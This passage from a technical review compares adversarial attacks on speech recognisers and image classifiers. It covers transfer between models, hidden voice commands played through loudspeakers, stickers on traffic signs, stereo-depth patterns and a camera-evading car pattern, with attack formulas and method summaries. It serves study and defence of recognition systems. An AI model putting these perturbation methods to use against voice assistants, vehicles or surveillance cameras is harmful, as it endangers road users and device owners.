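MFCC had a smaller effect than the recurrent network. Without MFCC, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, because the perturbation became increasingly specific to the surrogate. With MFCC, the number of steps made no difference. The researchers conclude that MFCC smooths the input, which helps each copy learn boundaries that are harder to cross. They offer no comparable explanation for the recurrent network's large effect.

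Attacks on pictures transferred less often than attacks on sound in the same system, so audio input alone does not seem to protect a recogniser from them. However, the system processed pictures in an odd way. The researchers laid the rows of each 128-by-128 picture end to end to form a list of 16,384 numbers, about as long as a one-second recording. This put vertically adjacent pixels 128 places apart, and the system then computed features designed for audio. The 19% figure therefore doesn't describe normal image classifiers, as the 100% figure on MNIST confirms.

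All the percentages come from tiny models that recognised a handful of words, and they do not carry over to full-size recognisers. Replacing the recurrent network more than doubled transfer in the small recogniser, but when the researchers trained large recognisers without one on LibriSpeech audiobooks, no examples transferred between them. The effects of vocabulary size and sequence length are not perfectly isolated either. The copies agreed on unaltered recordings 92% of the time, but only 87% with the larger vocabulary and 86% with the longer sequences, and lower agreement by itself makes transfer less likely.

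### Why long outputs are hard to transfer

A sentence comes out right only if every part of it does. Suppose an attacker wants a sentence of 50 characters, and each character has a 98% chance of appearing correctly in the new recogniser's transcript. If the characters succeed or fail independently, the whole sentence appears with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each character of an attacker's phrase has an independent 90% chance of transferring to another model, a 50-character phrase has about a 0.5% chance of transferring intact. Real errors are not independent, because a decoder with a dictionary may repair a single wrong letter, and one wrong word may lead to another.

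Still, the rule fits the small recogniser well. A single number transferred 42% of the time, so four independent numbers should all transfer 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, of the time. The measured rate was 4%.

The same calculation suggests that sentence length was not the only obstacle to transfer in the 2020 survey. With a vocabulary of 30 words, a single word transferred 19% of the time. At that rate, "open the door" should transfer in 0.7% of attempts, or about 15 of the survey's 2,253 examples for this command. None did, so a much larger vocabulary, a larger model or both must have reduced the chances further.

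Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested whether attacks on images would also stop transferring if the attacker specified more of the classifier's output. An ordinary targeted attack on CIFAR-10 fixes only the label that the classifier ranks as most likely. Their attacks also fixed the second, third and later labels. For example, an attack on a picture of an airplane might have to make the classifier rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. On the classifier whose weights the attacker had, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, however many labels the attacker fixed. On another classifier, the success rate fell from above 30% with one label towards 10%, about what they expected from chance, as the number of labels grew.

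They also made the goal easier for speech. They trained five small recognisers on LibriSpeech, and the attack only had to put the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these examples worked on another of the five recognisers, compared with none of the whole-sentence attacks in the 2020 survey. The recognisers had a newer design than DeepSpeech, which may account for part of the improvement. Even so, both experiments suggest that precise goals hinder transfer, since a more precise goal removed much of it between image models and a less precise one allowed some between speech models.

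### Making the perturbation more robust

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed that recognisers have any built-in protection. In their view, the examples in the 2020 survey failed because the perturbations were too closely fitted to one copy of DeepSpeech. They used the same attack but added a noise model to the search, so that the perturbation had to work despite noise, and limited it to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz. The attack had to get each two-second song clip transcribed as a command.

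Five of the ten commands transferred to other systems. Microsoft's speech service recognised "turn off the light" in 87 of 92 examples and "where is my car" in 120 of 141. But "turn off the light" never worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech, the models most similar to the surrogate, so similarity between models did not determine whether an attack transferred.

These figures overstate how readily the attacks transfer. The signal-to-noise ratio was between about 4 and 12 decibels, so the perturbation had between a quarter and almost two thirds of the song's amplitude. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten. And they saved the examples for each command at regular intervals during a single search, so the 92 examples amount to far fewer than 92 independent tests. The experiment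 shows that whole commands can transfer if the perturbation is strong enough, but gives little idea of how often a new attack would succeed.

It also revealed a possible reason for the earlier failures. DeepSpeech can recognise "weather" in sounds that last only about 120 milliseconds, too short for anyone to say the word. An attack that only has to fool DeepSpeech may therefore squeeze or stretch the letters in a way that another recogniser does not accept. The two-second clips gave the best results, and their letter timing was closer to real speech than that of the four-second clips. Chen and colleagues suggest that timing matters for transfer but did not test it separately. An image classifier processes the whole picture at once, so an attack on it has no such timing to match.

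### Pretraining on unlabelled speech

In September 2022, Olivier and colleagues got whole sentences to transfer at a much lower volume. They attacked recognisers built with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from recordings without transcripts. Earlier tests had mostly used DeepSpeech and similar models, which learn only from transcribed speech.

They altered 85 audiobook clips of three to seven seconds, and gave each one a target sentence of similar length. Their attack differed from Carlini and Wagner's in four ways:

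1. It minimised the combined loss of two surrogates, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. HuBERT learns by predicting which group of similar sounds each hidden stretch of a recording belongs to.
2. It kept the limit on the perturbation fixed instead of lowering it after each success, and ran for 10,000 steps.
3. It left dropout switched on. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network at each step, so the perturbation could not depend on any one of them.
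4. It checked the perturbation on a third model, Data2Vec, and kept the version that worked best there.

The perturbations averaged 30 decibels below the speech, about 1/32 of its amplitude. The researchers then tried the same recordings on 12 recognisers that they had not used in the attack. They measured success as

1 − WER(transcript, target sentence), or 0 if the result is negative,

where WER is the word error rate. If the target has ten words and the transcript gets two of them wrong, the score is 80%. A score of 50% thus means that about half the words matched, and it does not show how often the complete sentence came out. The last column measures untargeted success, which is the word error rate against the words actually spoken, capped at 100%.

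| Recognisers not used in the attack | Pretraining on unlabelled speech | Match with target sentence | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec | Audiobooks, like the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM | Audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| Another wav2vec 2.0 model | A different collection, Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
| Four others | None | 6–8% | 63–91% |

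The attacker's chosen sentences largely transferred when the new model had been pretrained on the same kind of unlabelled recordings as the surrogates, partly when it had been pretrained on different ones, and hardly at all when it had no such pretraining. The last four models still got most of the spoken words wrong. The adversarial recordings were much better at causing transcription errors than at producing a chosen sentence, so comparing untargeted attacks on images with targeted attacks on speech exaggerates the difference in transfer.

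These models also differed in ways other than pretraining. To isolate its effect, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 models of the same design without it and repeated the attack in a simpler form, counting matching characters instead of words. The match was 25–47% when both the surrogate and the new model were pretrained and the surrogate had also learned from 960 hours of transcribed speech. It was 7–11% when only the surrogate was pretrained, and 2–4% when only the new model was. When neither was pretrained, it was 19–23%, around the 20% above which the researchers count an attack as partly successful.

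The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have affected the result. To check this, the researchers included a pretrained model that used only ten hours of transcribed speech for training. Its word error rate was 11.1%, almost the same as the 11.3% of a model without pretraining. Attacks from the two large pretrained surrogates reached about 43% on the pretrained model and 7–11% on the one without pretraining, so accuracy does not explain the difference.

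Dropout also mattered. With dropout off, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred. Keeping it on, however, did not make attacks transfer between models without pretraining.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes different models learn the same features. Low and high frequencies carry much of the same information, and people can follow speech with most frequencies filtered out, so two models that learn only to transcribe may rely on different cues. During pretraining, a model has to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. It therefore benefits from learning as many cues as possible, and two such models should have more in common. An attack that aims to produce a whole chosen sentence depends on many cues at once, which would explain why it needs so much overlap between models to spread.

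This explanation is plausible, but *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* does not measure the overlap. An earlier version of the paper called self-supervised learning "the main cause" of transfer, but the abstract of the 2023 conference version calls it "a major cause".

### Starting from a spoken command

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on commercial services that sends them no queries while building the examples. It hides commands such as "call my wife" in songs. The attack starts from a recording of the command made by a speech synthesiser, whereas most attacks start from silence or random noise. A program then looks for the place in the song where the voice can be quietest while four surrogate models still transcribe the command.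 Two of these models are convolutional networks and two are based on Transformers, so the perturbation cannot rely on the peculiarities of one design.

The attack then refines the perturbation on one surrogate after another, in an order that changes randomly each round. For the surrogate in position j, the update is

δⱼ = δ₀ − α · (1/j) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gⱼ₋₁),

where δ₀ is the perturbation at the start of the round, α the step size and gᵢ the gradient that this surrogate gives at δᵢ. The third surrogate, for example, computes gradients at the starting perturbation and at the versions already adjusted for the first two. At the end of the round, the attack averages the versions from all four surrogates and mixes the average with δ₀. Throughout, the perturbation may be louder where the song is loud but has to stay quiet where the song is quiet.

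All ten commands worked on the speech services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average of 22 decibels. The transcript had to match the command exactly. Another 20 commands worked on all four services. For comparison, Fang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with the first ten commands, and it failed for every command on all four services.

A score of 100% here means that at least one example worked for each command, not that every example did. The spoken starting point probably also helped a lot, because the attack succeeded for 81% of the commands on average even with a single surrogate. The average rose to 99% with two surrogates and 100% with four.

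Some of the command remained audible. Thirty-eight people listened to the examples and classified each one as normal, noisy or containing background speech. Through loudspeakers, they reported speech 15% of the time and recognised 4% of the commands after a second hearing. With noise-cancelling headphones, the figures rose to 46% and 23%. When a listener can make out the command, the recording is no longer an adversarial example in the strict sense.

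The results nevertheless weaken the claim by Olivier and colleagues that transfer requires self-supervised pretraining in both models. Whisper learned from transcribed recordings, yet all ten commands worked on its large-v3 version, at an average of 23 decibels. Faint perturbations that start from nothing may need such pretraining to transfer, but stronger ones that start as speech can transfer without it.

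Abdullah and colleagues had expected accurate recognisers to resist transfer, because most of the features that blocked it in their experiment also improve accuracy. Fang and colleagues instead saw signs that more accurate recognisers tend to be easier to fool, perhaps because they pick up faint sounds better. The perturbations that succeeded on Whisper were on average 18 decibels quieter than the speech for the base version and 24 decibels quieter for the large one, so the large version was fooled by perturbations with about half the amplitude.

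This attack greatly narrows the gap between speech and images. Its average of 22 decibels on the speech services is slightly stronger than a limit of 8 levels per pixel, by the earlier brightness-based conversion. At that limit, the 2025 attack on vision-language models worked for most pictures with GPT-4o but very few with Claude 3.5. The speech attack had a higher success rate and had to produce exact text, but it needed only one success per command and could leave part of the command audible. These results don't settle which kind of commercial system is easier to attack.

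### Fine-tuned versions of public models

Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. The 2020 survey had already suggested that attacks might transfer to such models. CommanderSong, an earlier attack that hid commands in music, had transferred from the open recogniser Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

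Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues tested this directly in *TransferBreaker* (October 2026). They fine-tuned four public speech recognisers (two versions of Whisper, one of wav2vec 2.0, and Meta's MMS-1B) on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker knew only the original public model and used it to build each perturbation, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 27 decibels. By the same conversion, a perturbation at 27 decibels is about as strong as changing every pixel by six levels.

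The attack raised the fine-tuned recognisers' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% across the four models and three languages. For one version of Whisper in Arabic, the rate rose from 24.7% to 110%. Models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and changes them only to a limited extent, so the private model remains sensitive to many of the same changes to the audio.

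The attack is untargeted, so it makes the transcript useless but does not show that an attacker could make a private recogniser write a chosen sentence. It therefore does not contradict the 2020 survey, in which the attacker wanted exact text and the copies started from different weights or diverged over a full training run.

Nafez and colleagues also propose a defence. For a small perturbation budget ε, standard adversarial training amounts to minimising

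L + ε · ‖∇L‖,

where L is the private model's loss and ‖∇L‖ the size of its gradient. The model has to become less sensitive in every direction, which is difficult in a task with long outputs and a large vocabulary. If the attacker has only the public model, the defender can concentrate on the direction u that an attack on the public model would take:

L + ε · (∇L · u).

TransferBreaker therefore trains the private model on perturbations built against the unchanged public model. About half the time, it instead uses perturbations built from the gradients of both models, because these also exploit weaknesses that the two still share. The loss also penalises the distance between the private model's internal representation of the altered recording and the public model's representation of the original, which keeps the perturbation from moving the representation far.

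The table compares the average word error rates after three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | No attack | Attack built on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker removes most of the damage and reduces accuracy on ordinary speech less than standard adversarial training does, but it works best against attackers who do not know about it. An attacker who knows about it can take the same public model, apply the same training method with other recordings, and build attacks on the result. In tests on Polish and Portuguese with three of the models, such attacks still caused word error rates of 37–49%, compared with 17–33% for attacks built on the public model itself.

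## Do the attacks survive cameras, loudspeakers and real rooms?

Attacks on both images and sound can work in the physical world, but usually only if the attacker makes the perturbation stronger and designs it to withstand distortion from cameras, loudspeakers and rooms. In published tests on commercial products, hidden commands have fooled voice assistants more often than altered signs have fooled cars, but the tests differed a lot in what the attacker could try and what counted as a success.

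### What a camera does to a perturbation

An attacker who hangs a printed picture on a wall has less control over the pixels a model receives than one who edits the image file. The printer gets some colours wrong, the lighting changes the brightness, and the camera adds noise and often compresses the result. Distance weakens fine patterns most, because each camera pixel averages the light from many printed dots. If a square pattern is 600 dots wide but only 20 pixels across in the camera's picture, each pixel averages a block of 30 by 30 dots, or 900 in total. A perturbation disappears if it brightens half the dots in each block and darkens the other half equally.

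In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how often attacks survive being printed and photographed. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to the classifier Inception v3. They did not adapt the perturbations to the camera. Each row of the table covers about 100 pictures, in which no pixel value was changed by more than 16 brightness levels. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that no longer fooled the classifier after the pictures were photographed.

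| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, accuracy on photographed prints of the unaltered pictures was 71% to 80%. The attack that works in repeated steps lowered accuracy the most on the files but the least on the photographs, perhaps because it finds subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, so few survive being photographed. When each pixel could change by at most 2 levels, photographing undid 61% to 82% of attacks, depending on the method.

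Repeated-step attacks were undone more often when the pictures were chosen because the classifier mislabelled them with high confidence. The share undone rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for attacks aimed at any wrong label, and from 72.2% to 87.5% for those aimed at the least likely one. Kurakin and colleagues also tested distortions one at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on most attacks, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of those made with repeated steps.

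These results limit the contrast Qin and colleagues drew between photographed images and speech played over the air. Crude, fairly strong image attacks still worked after the images were photographed, but more precise ones often failed, much as Carlini and Wagner's recordings did when played through a loudspeaker.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can prepare a perturbation for the camera by simulating many distortions during the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered picture x′ that solves

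maximise E[log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x))],

where r is a random distortion, such as a rotation, a change of distance or a change of lighting, and E is the average over all such distortions. P is the probability of the target label t, d measures how different the two distorted pictures look, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

At every step, the program draws a new batch of distortions, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average gradient. Suppose a small change raises the log-probability of "toaster" by 0.5 when the camera faces the picture directly, but lowers it by 0.2 at each of four other angles. The average effect is (0.5 − 0.8)/5 = −0.06, so the search moves away from that change, although an ordinary attack would have used it.

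The same method works for solid objects. The attacker fixes the object's shape and searches for a surface colouring, and r becomes rendering the object from a random position. For a given position, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so gradients are easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, designed so that Inception v3 would label them "rifle" and "espresso". The simulation they used to design the objects included camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier gave the chosen label for 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball ones, and the correct label for only 2% and 10%.

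Athalye and colleagues report that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of distortions, and that solid objects require larger perturbations than flat pictures. They also had access to the classifier's weights.

### Glasses, stickers and patches

An attack can also survive the camera by changing a small area a great deal. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues printed patterns on the frames of glasses to fool face recognition. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this attack could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. Strong colours in large blocks survive blur and distance much better than faint changes spread over the whole picture.

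Later attacks applied the same idea to adversarial patches, which are printed patterns stuck on an object or placed in a scene. Traffic signs became the usual target. A hiding attack puts stickers on a real sign so that the software misses it, while an appearing attack uses a poster to make the software detect a sign that isn't there. RP2, an attack from 2018, hid signs 63.5% of the time from the model it was built for, and an attack from 2022 reached 98.8%. People can easily see the stickers but may mistake them for graffiti or wear.

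### Tests on commercial cars

An attack that often succeeds on a research model may still fail on a car whose software the attacker has never seen. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. This showed that such attacks can work, but a result from one system can't establish how many cars are vulnerable.

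*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports a broader test. The researchers drove four recent cars from popular brands at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in bright daylight. They made stickers for stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs using three published hiding attacks, each built separately on two surrogate models. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, each tested three times.

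Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time. The stickers never fooled a car in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they fooled the same car about the stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. One of the two successes was RP2, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%. The 2022 attack had previously worked on a commercial car but failed on all four cars in this test.

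Wang and colleagues found one likely obstacle by showing a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds and then hiding it. When they drove past the spot up to a minute later, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment at which the car could detect it. If they work 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of only

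0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The same memory helps an appearing attack, because one false detection is enough. If the attack has a 10% chance of working at each of the ten moments, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs still resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled did have a memory. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own software probably mattered too. The slow speed may also have helped by giving the cars more time to detect each sign.

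### A patterned car and a licence-plate camera

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising a vehicle, so an automatic search may miss the car, although anyone watching the footage would still see it.

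TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how Swearingen made the pattern. A program generates a design, checks whether detection software still recognises the object under it, and adjusts the design if it does. Swearingen reports running about 31 million tests and evading all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including some used in systems associated with Flock.

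The drive past the camera was a public demonstration without a measured success rate, though Swearingen said it proved the pattern effective. A controlled test would compare many passes with and without the pattern, at different speeds and in different light.

### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. For cameras a distance B apart, the depth is

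Z = f · B / s,

where s is the shift in pixels and f the focal length, also in pixels. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

A repeating pattern makes the shift between the two images ambiguous, because each stripe looks like its neighbours. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) uses cameras 0.3 metres apart, which it describes as typical for autonomous driving. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit almost as well, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

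Repeating a pattern may not be enough to fool the software. In one example from *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the software estimated its distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The attack became effective when the researchers also optimised regular gaps between the repeated blocks.

According to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. They tested a real vehicle at a controlled site, but the university's account gives neither the size of the errors nor a success rate.

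Stereo errors are only weak evidence that neural networks are fragile, because conventional algorithms make the same mistake. The two pictures are ambiguous, and Rampazzi points out that the problem can occur naturally, for example with a striped fence. Other attacks work differently. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that makes an object blend into its surroundings. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes placing a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The cover created a false surface much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean.

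### What a room does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker and a microphone reproduce some frequencies badly, and the room adds noise and echoes. If s[n] is the n-th sample that the attacker plays, the microphone records roughly

h₀s[n] + h₁s[n−1] + h₂s[n−2] + … + w[n],

where w is noise and the numbers h are the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record after a single click. An echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives 10 milliseconds late, or 160 samples at the usual rate. The recogniser therefore receives many overlapping copies of the perturbation, each with a different delay and strength.

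Even a delay without echo can break an attack. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of adversarial recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. DeepSpeech's transcripts then differed from the target sentence by up to 30 letters, although the recordings were otherwise unchanged. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, and the attack was tuned to exactly where those frames began. Adding 320 or 640 samples of silence restored the original alignment.

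An attacker in a real room can't control this alignment. Sound travels 2.1 centimetres in the time between two samples, so even a small change in the microphone's position shifts the signal, and the attacker doesn't know exactly when the device starts recording. Dörr and colleagues therefore added a random amount of silence at every step of the search, which brought the transcripts closer to the target in over-the-air tests.

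Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, adapted expectation over transformation to sound. Their attack on DeepSpeech solves

minimise E[L(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w, t) + c · ‖δ‖],

where B keeps only the frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. The symbol ∗ stands for adding the echoes of a room with impulse response h. L is DeepSpeech's loss for the target phrase t, and c limits the size of the perturbation. The average covers random noise w and 615 impulse responses recorded in real places, which do the same job as the random viewpoints in the attack on pictures.

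They also tested what each part contributed. Without the frequency filter or without the noise, the attack never worked over the air. Without the echoes, it could still produce "hello world", but the perturbation had to be louder than the music it was hidden in, with SNRs of about −4 decibels. Simulating echoes raised the SNRs to 9.3 and 11.8 decibels for the two pieces of music, so a perturbation with about a fifth of the amplitude was enough.

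### Commands played through a loudspeaker

*CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs and played them to a phone, which recorded them for the open recogniser Kaldi. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) did the same against commercial assistants without knowing their weights. Protopopov (2026) attacked the newer wav2vec 2.0 in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. The table compares these three attacks with the one on DeepSpeech.

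| Target | Distance | Success | SNR | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 2018 | 1.5 m | 60–96% | 1.3–1.7 dB | about 2 hours |
| DeepSpeech, 2018 | 0.5 m | 10 of 10 plays | 0.2–13.4 dB | not reported |
| Four commercial assistants and IBM's speech service, 2020 | 5 cm to 2 m | 49 of 50 commands | 8–12 dB on average | about 1,500 queries per service |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2026 | not reported | 4 of 10 plays | not reported | 11.5 hours |

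The success figures measure different things. *CommanderSong* counts the share of words that Kaldi recognised, not the share of complete commands. The perturbations for the two commands played over the air had more than four fifths of the song's amplitude. When the researchers gave Kaldi the sound files directly, the same commands needed only about a fifth as much. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs played over the air. Most of those who heard noise blamed the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody made out a word of the commands.

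Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech with three short phrases, each hidden in two pieces of music. For every combination, they played 500 versions ten times each and chose one that succeeded every time. A version that really works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten plays, so some of the chosen versions were probably less reliable than they looked. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal. Nobody heard the phrase unprompted, and at most 8% picked it from a list of eight.

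The 98% success rate for commercial assistants depends on a lenient rule, because Chen and colleagues counted a command as successful if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. About three quarters of the commands worked in more than a third of plays. The longest distance in the table comes from one command to an Amazon Echo, while a command to Microsoft's Cortana worked at up to 50 centimetres.

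A plain synthetic voice triggered the devices every time, so the attack is useful only for hiding the command from people who might hear it. When the researchers mixed plain speech into a song loudly enough to work about as often as the attack, 43% of listeners recognised most of the command the first time they heard it. No listeners did so with the attack's altered songs, although only 17.5% thought those songs sounded normal.

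Such attacks can also stop working without warning. In January 2019, the researchers' recordings triggered all seven commands they tried on Apple's Siri, but by July the recordings no longer worked, probably because Siri had changed.

Precise attacks over the air are still hard against newer recognisers. Protopopov used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step of the search, along with random delays and a penalty for sound that louder sounds would not mask. The best recording produced the exact phrase in four of ten plays and got about 91% of its words right overall. No play succeeded when either the simulated rooms or the masking penalty was removed. The second result is surprising, because the penalty is meant to make the perturbation quieter. However, the version without the penalty took one hour to compute instead of 11.5, so the longer search may explain the improvement. The final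 recording still sounded noisy.

Attacks with easier goals have done better. The voice-conversion attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* only had to ruin the transcript. After playback and re-recording, the word error rate was 78.2% for the converted speech and 7.5% for unaltered speech. The test used one indoor set-up, with the phone facing the loudspeaker. The *GhostPrefix* sounds described earlier also worked through loudspeakers.

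Other people talking can also interfere with a played command. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) prepares for this by mixing a random piece of human speech into its adversarial music at every step of the search, in addition to simulated echoes.

### A sticker stays, a sound passes

In tests on commercial products, attackers succeeded with 49 of 50 voice commands but only 2 of 30 combinations of car and sign. Much of this difference comes from how the tests were run, so it doesn't by itself contradict the view that vision is easier to fool. Attackers could query the speech services while preparing their recordings but had no such access to the cars' software. Voice commands also had many chances to work. A recording that works in a third of plays has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five plays (1 − (2/3)⁵), whereas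 stickers that hide a sign a third of the time at each of five moments have only a 0.4% chance of hiding it at all five.

After the attacker leaves, a sticker can affect every passing car, from many angles, for as long as it stays in place. But anyone can notice and remove it, and a pattern strong enough to work from a distance and in poor light is usually conspicuous.

A sound leaves nothing behind, but it has to reach the microphone at a useful volume while the device is listening. People nearby may hear the noise or notice the device responding. But Yakura and Sakuma point out that one broadcast could reach many devices at once, while a picture has to be in front of a particular camera. Their recordings worked over FM radio, though the transmitter and receiver were in the same room. A broadcast to many homes would reach different devices in rooms with different echoes, but the attacker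 might need only a few of them to carry out the command.

None of these studies documents a confirmed malicious use of either kind of attack. They describe researchers' experiments and, in the Toyota case, a demonstration by someone who wants people to be able to avoid tracking. Real attacks could be hard to recognise, because a missed sign or an unexpected voice command looks much like an ordinary error unless someone keeps the sticker or the recording.

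## Does the difference persist in models that both see and hear?

Small perturbations to images and to audio have done roughly equal damage to encoders that handle both. Nobody seems to have run a matched test on a complete language model that accepts both. When attackers instead add plainly misleading words to a video, on-screen text has worked better than speech.

### Two encoders, one language model

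Multimodal language models such as Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, take pictures, sound and text as input and answer in words. Jain and colleagues divide this process into three steps. A separate encoder for each kind of input turns it into vectors (lists of numbers), a fusion step combines the vectors, and a decoder writes the answer.

The fusion step can be simple. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in VideoLLaMA2, another open model. A CLIP-based encoder processes the pictures, and a separate encoder processes the sound. An extra layer converts the sound vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The model then puts the vectors for the pictures, the sound and the user's question into one sequence, which 28 Transformer layers process together.

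This design removes several differences between older vision and speech systems. Both inputs lead to the same kind of output, so an attacker can use either to pursue the same goal, such as making the model answer "horse" for a video of a cat. Neither input has its own fixed list of labels or CTC decoder. But the encoders still differ. VideoLLaMA2's sound encoder starts from a fixed summary of 128 mel frequency bands, whereas image encoders learn directly from pixels. Jain and colleagues add that encoders often inherit weaknesses from their earlier, separate training, which helps explain why perturbations made on CLIP also mislead commercial vision-language models.

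For a small perturbation δ of the picture or the sound, the loss changes by about

g · (Jδ),

where Jδ is how far the encoder's output vectors move and g is the gradient of the loss for those vectors. The two senses can differ in either factor. One encoder may react more strongly to small changes, or the language model may rely more on what one of the encoders supplies.

### The same limits for pictures and sounds

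The closest thing to a matched test of pictures and sounds covers only the encoders. ImageBind and AudioCLIP give a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" similar vectors, and can label an input by finding the text with the nearest vector. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent to alter 100 pictures and 100 sounds so that their vectors moved towards those of randomly chosen labels. The table shows how often the encoder then gave the chosen label.

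| Encoder | Pictures, limit 0.004 | Sounds, limit 0.005 | Sounds, limit 0.01 | Sounds, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 93% | 13% | 67% | 100% |
| AudioCLIP | 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

With changes to pictures limited to one brightness level out of 255, ImageBind was much harder to steer through sound than through pictures, but AudioCLIP was not. This may be because AudioCLIP learned from sounds paired with text, and ImageBind did not. ImageBind labelled only 23% of unaltered sounds correctly, compared with 67% of pictures, and an encoder that connects sounds to words poorly may also be hard to push towards a particular word. AudioCLIP also takes sound as a waveform, while ImageBind takes a spectrogram, a map of intensity by time and frequency, so the same limit allows different changes.

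*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four attacks, at the same nominal limits, on ImageNet pictures and everyday sounds. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Encoder | Pictures, no attack | Pictures, limit 2/255 | Pictures, limit 4/255 | Sounds, no attack | Sounds, limit 2/255 | Sounds, limit 4/255 |
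|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBind | 82.9% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
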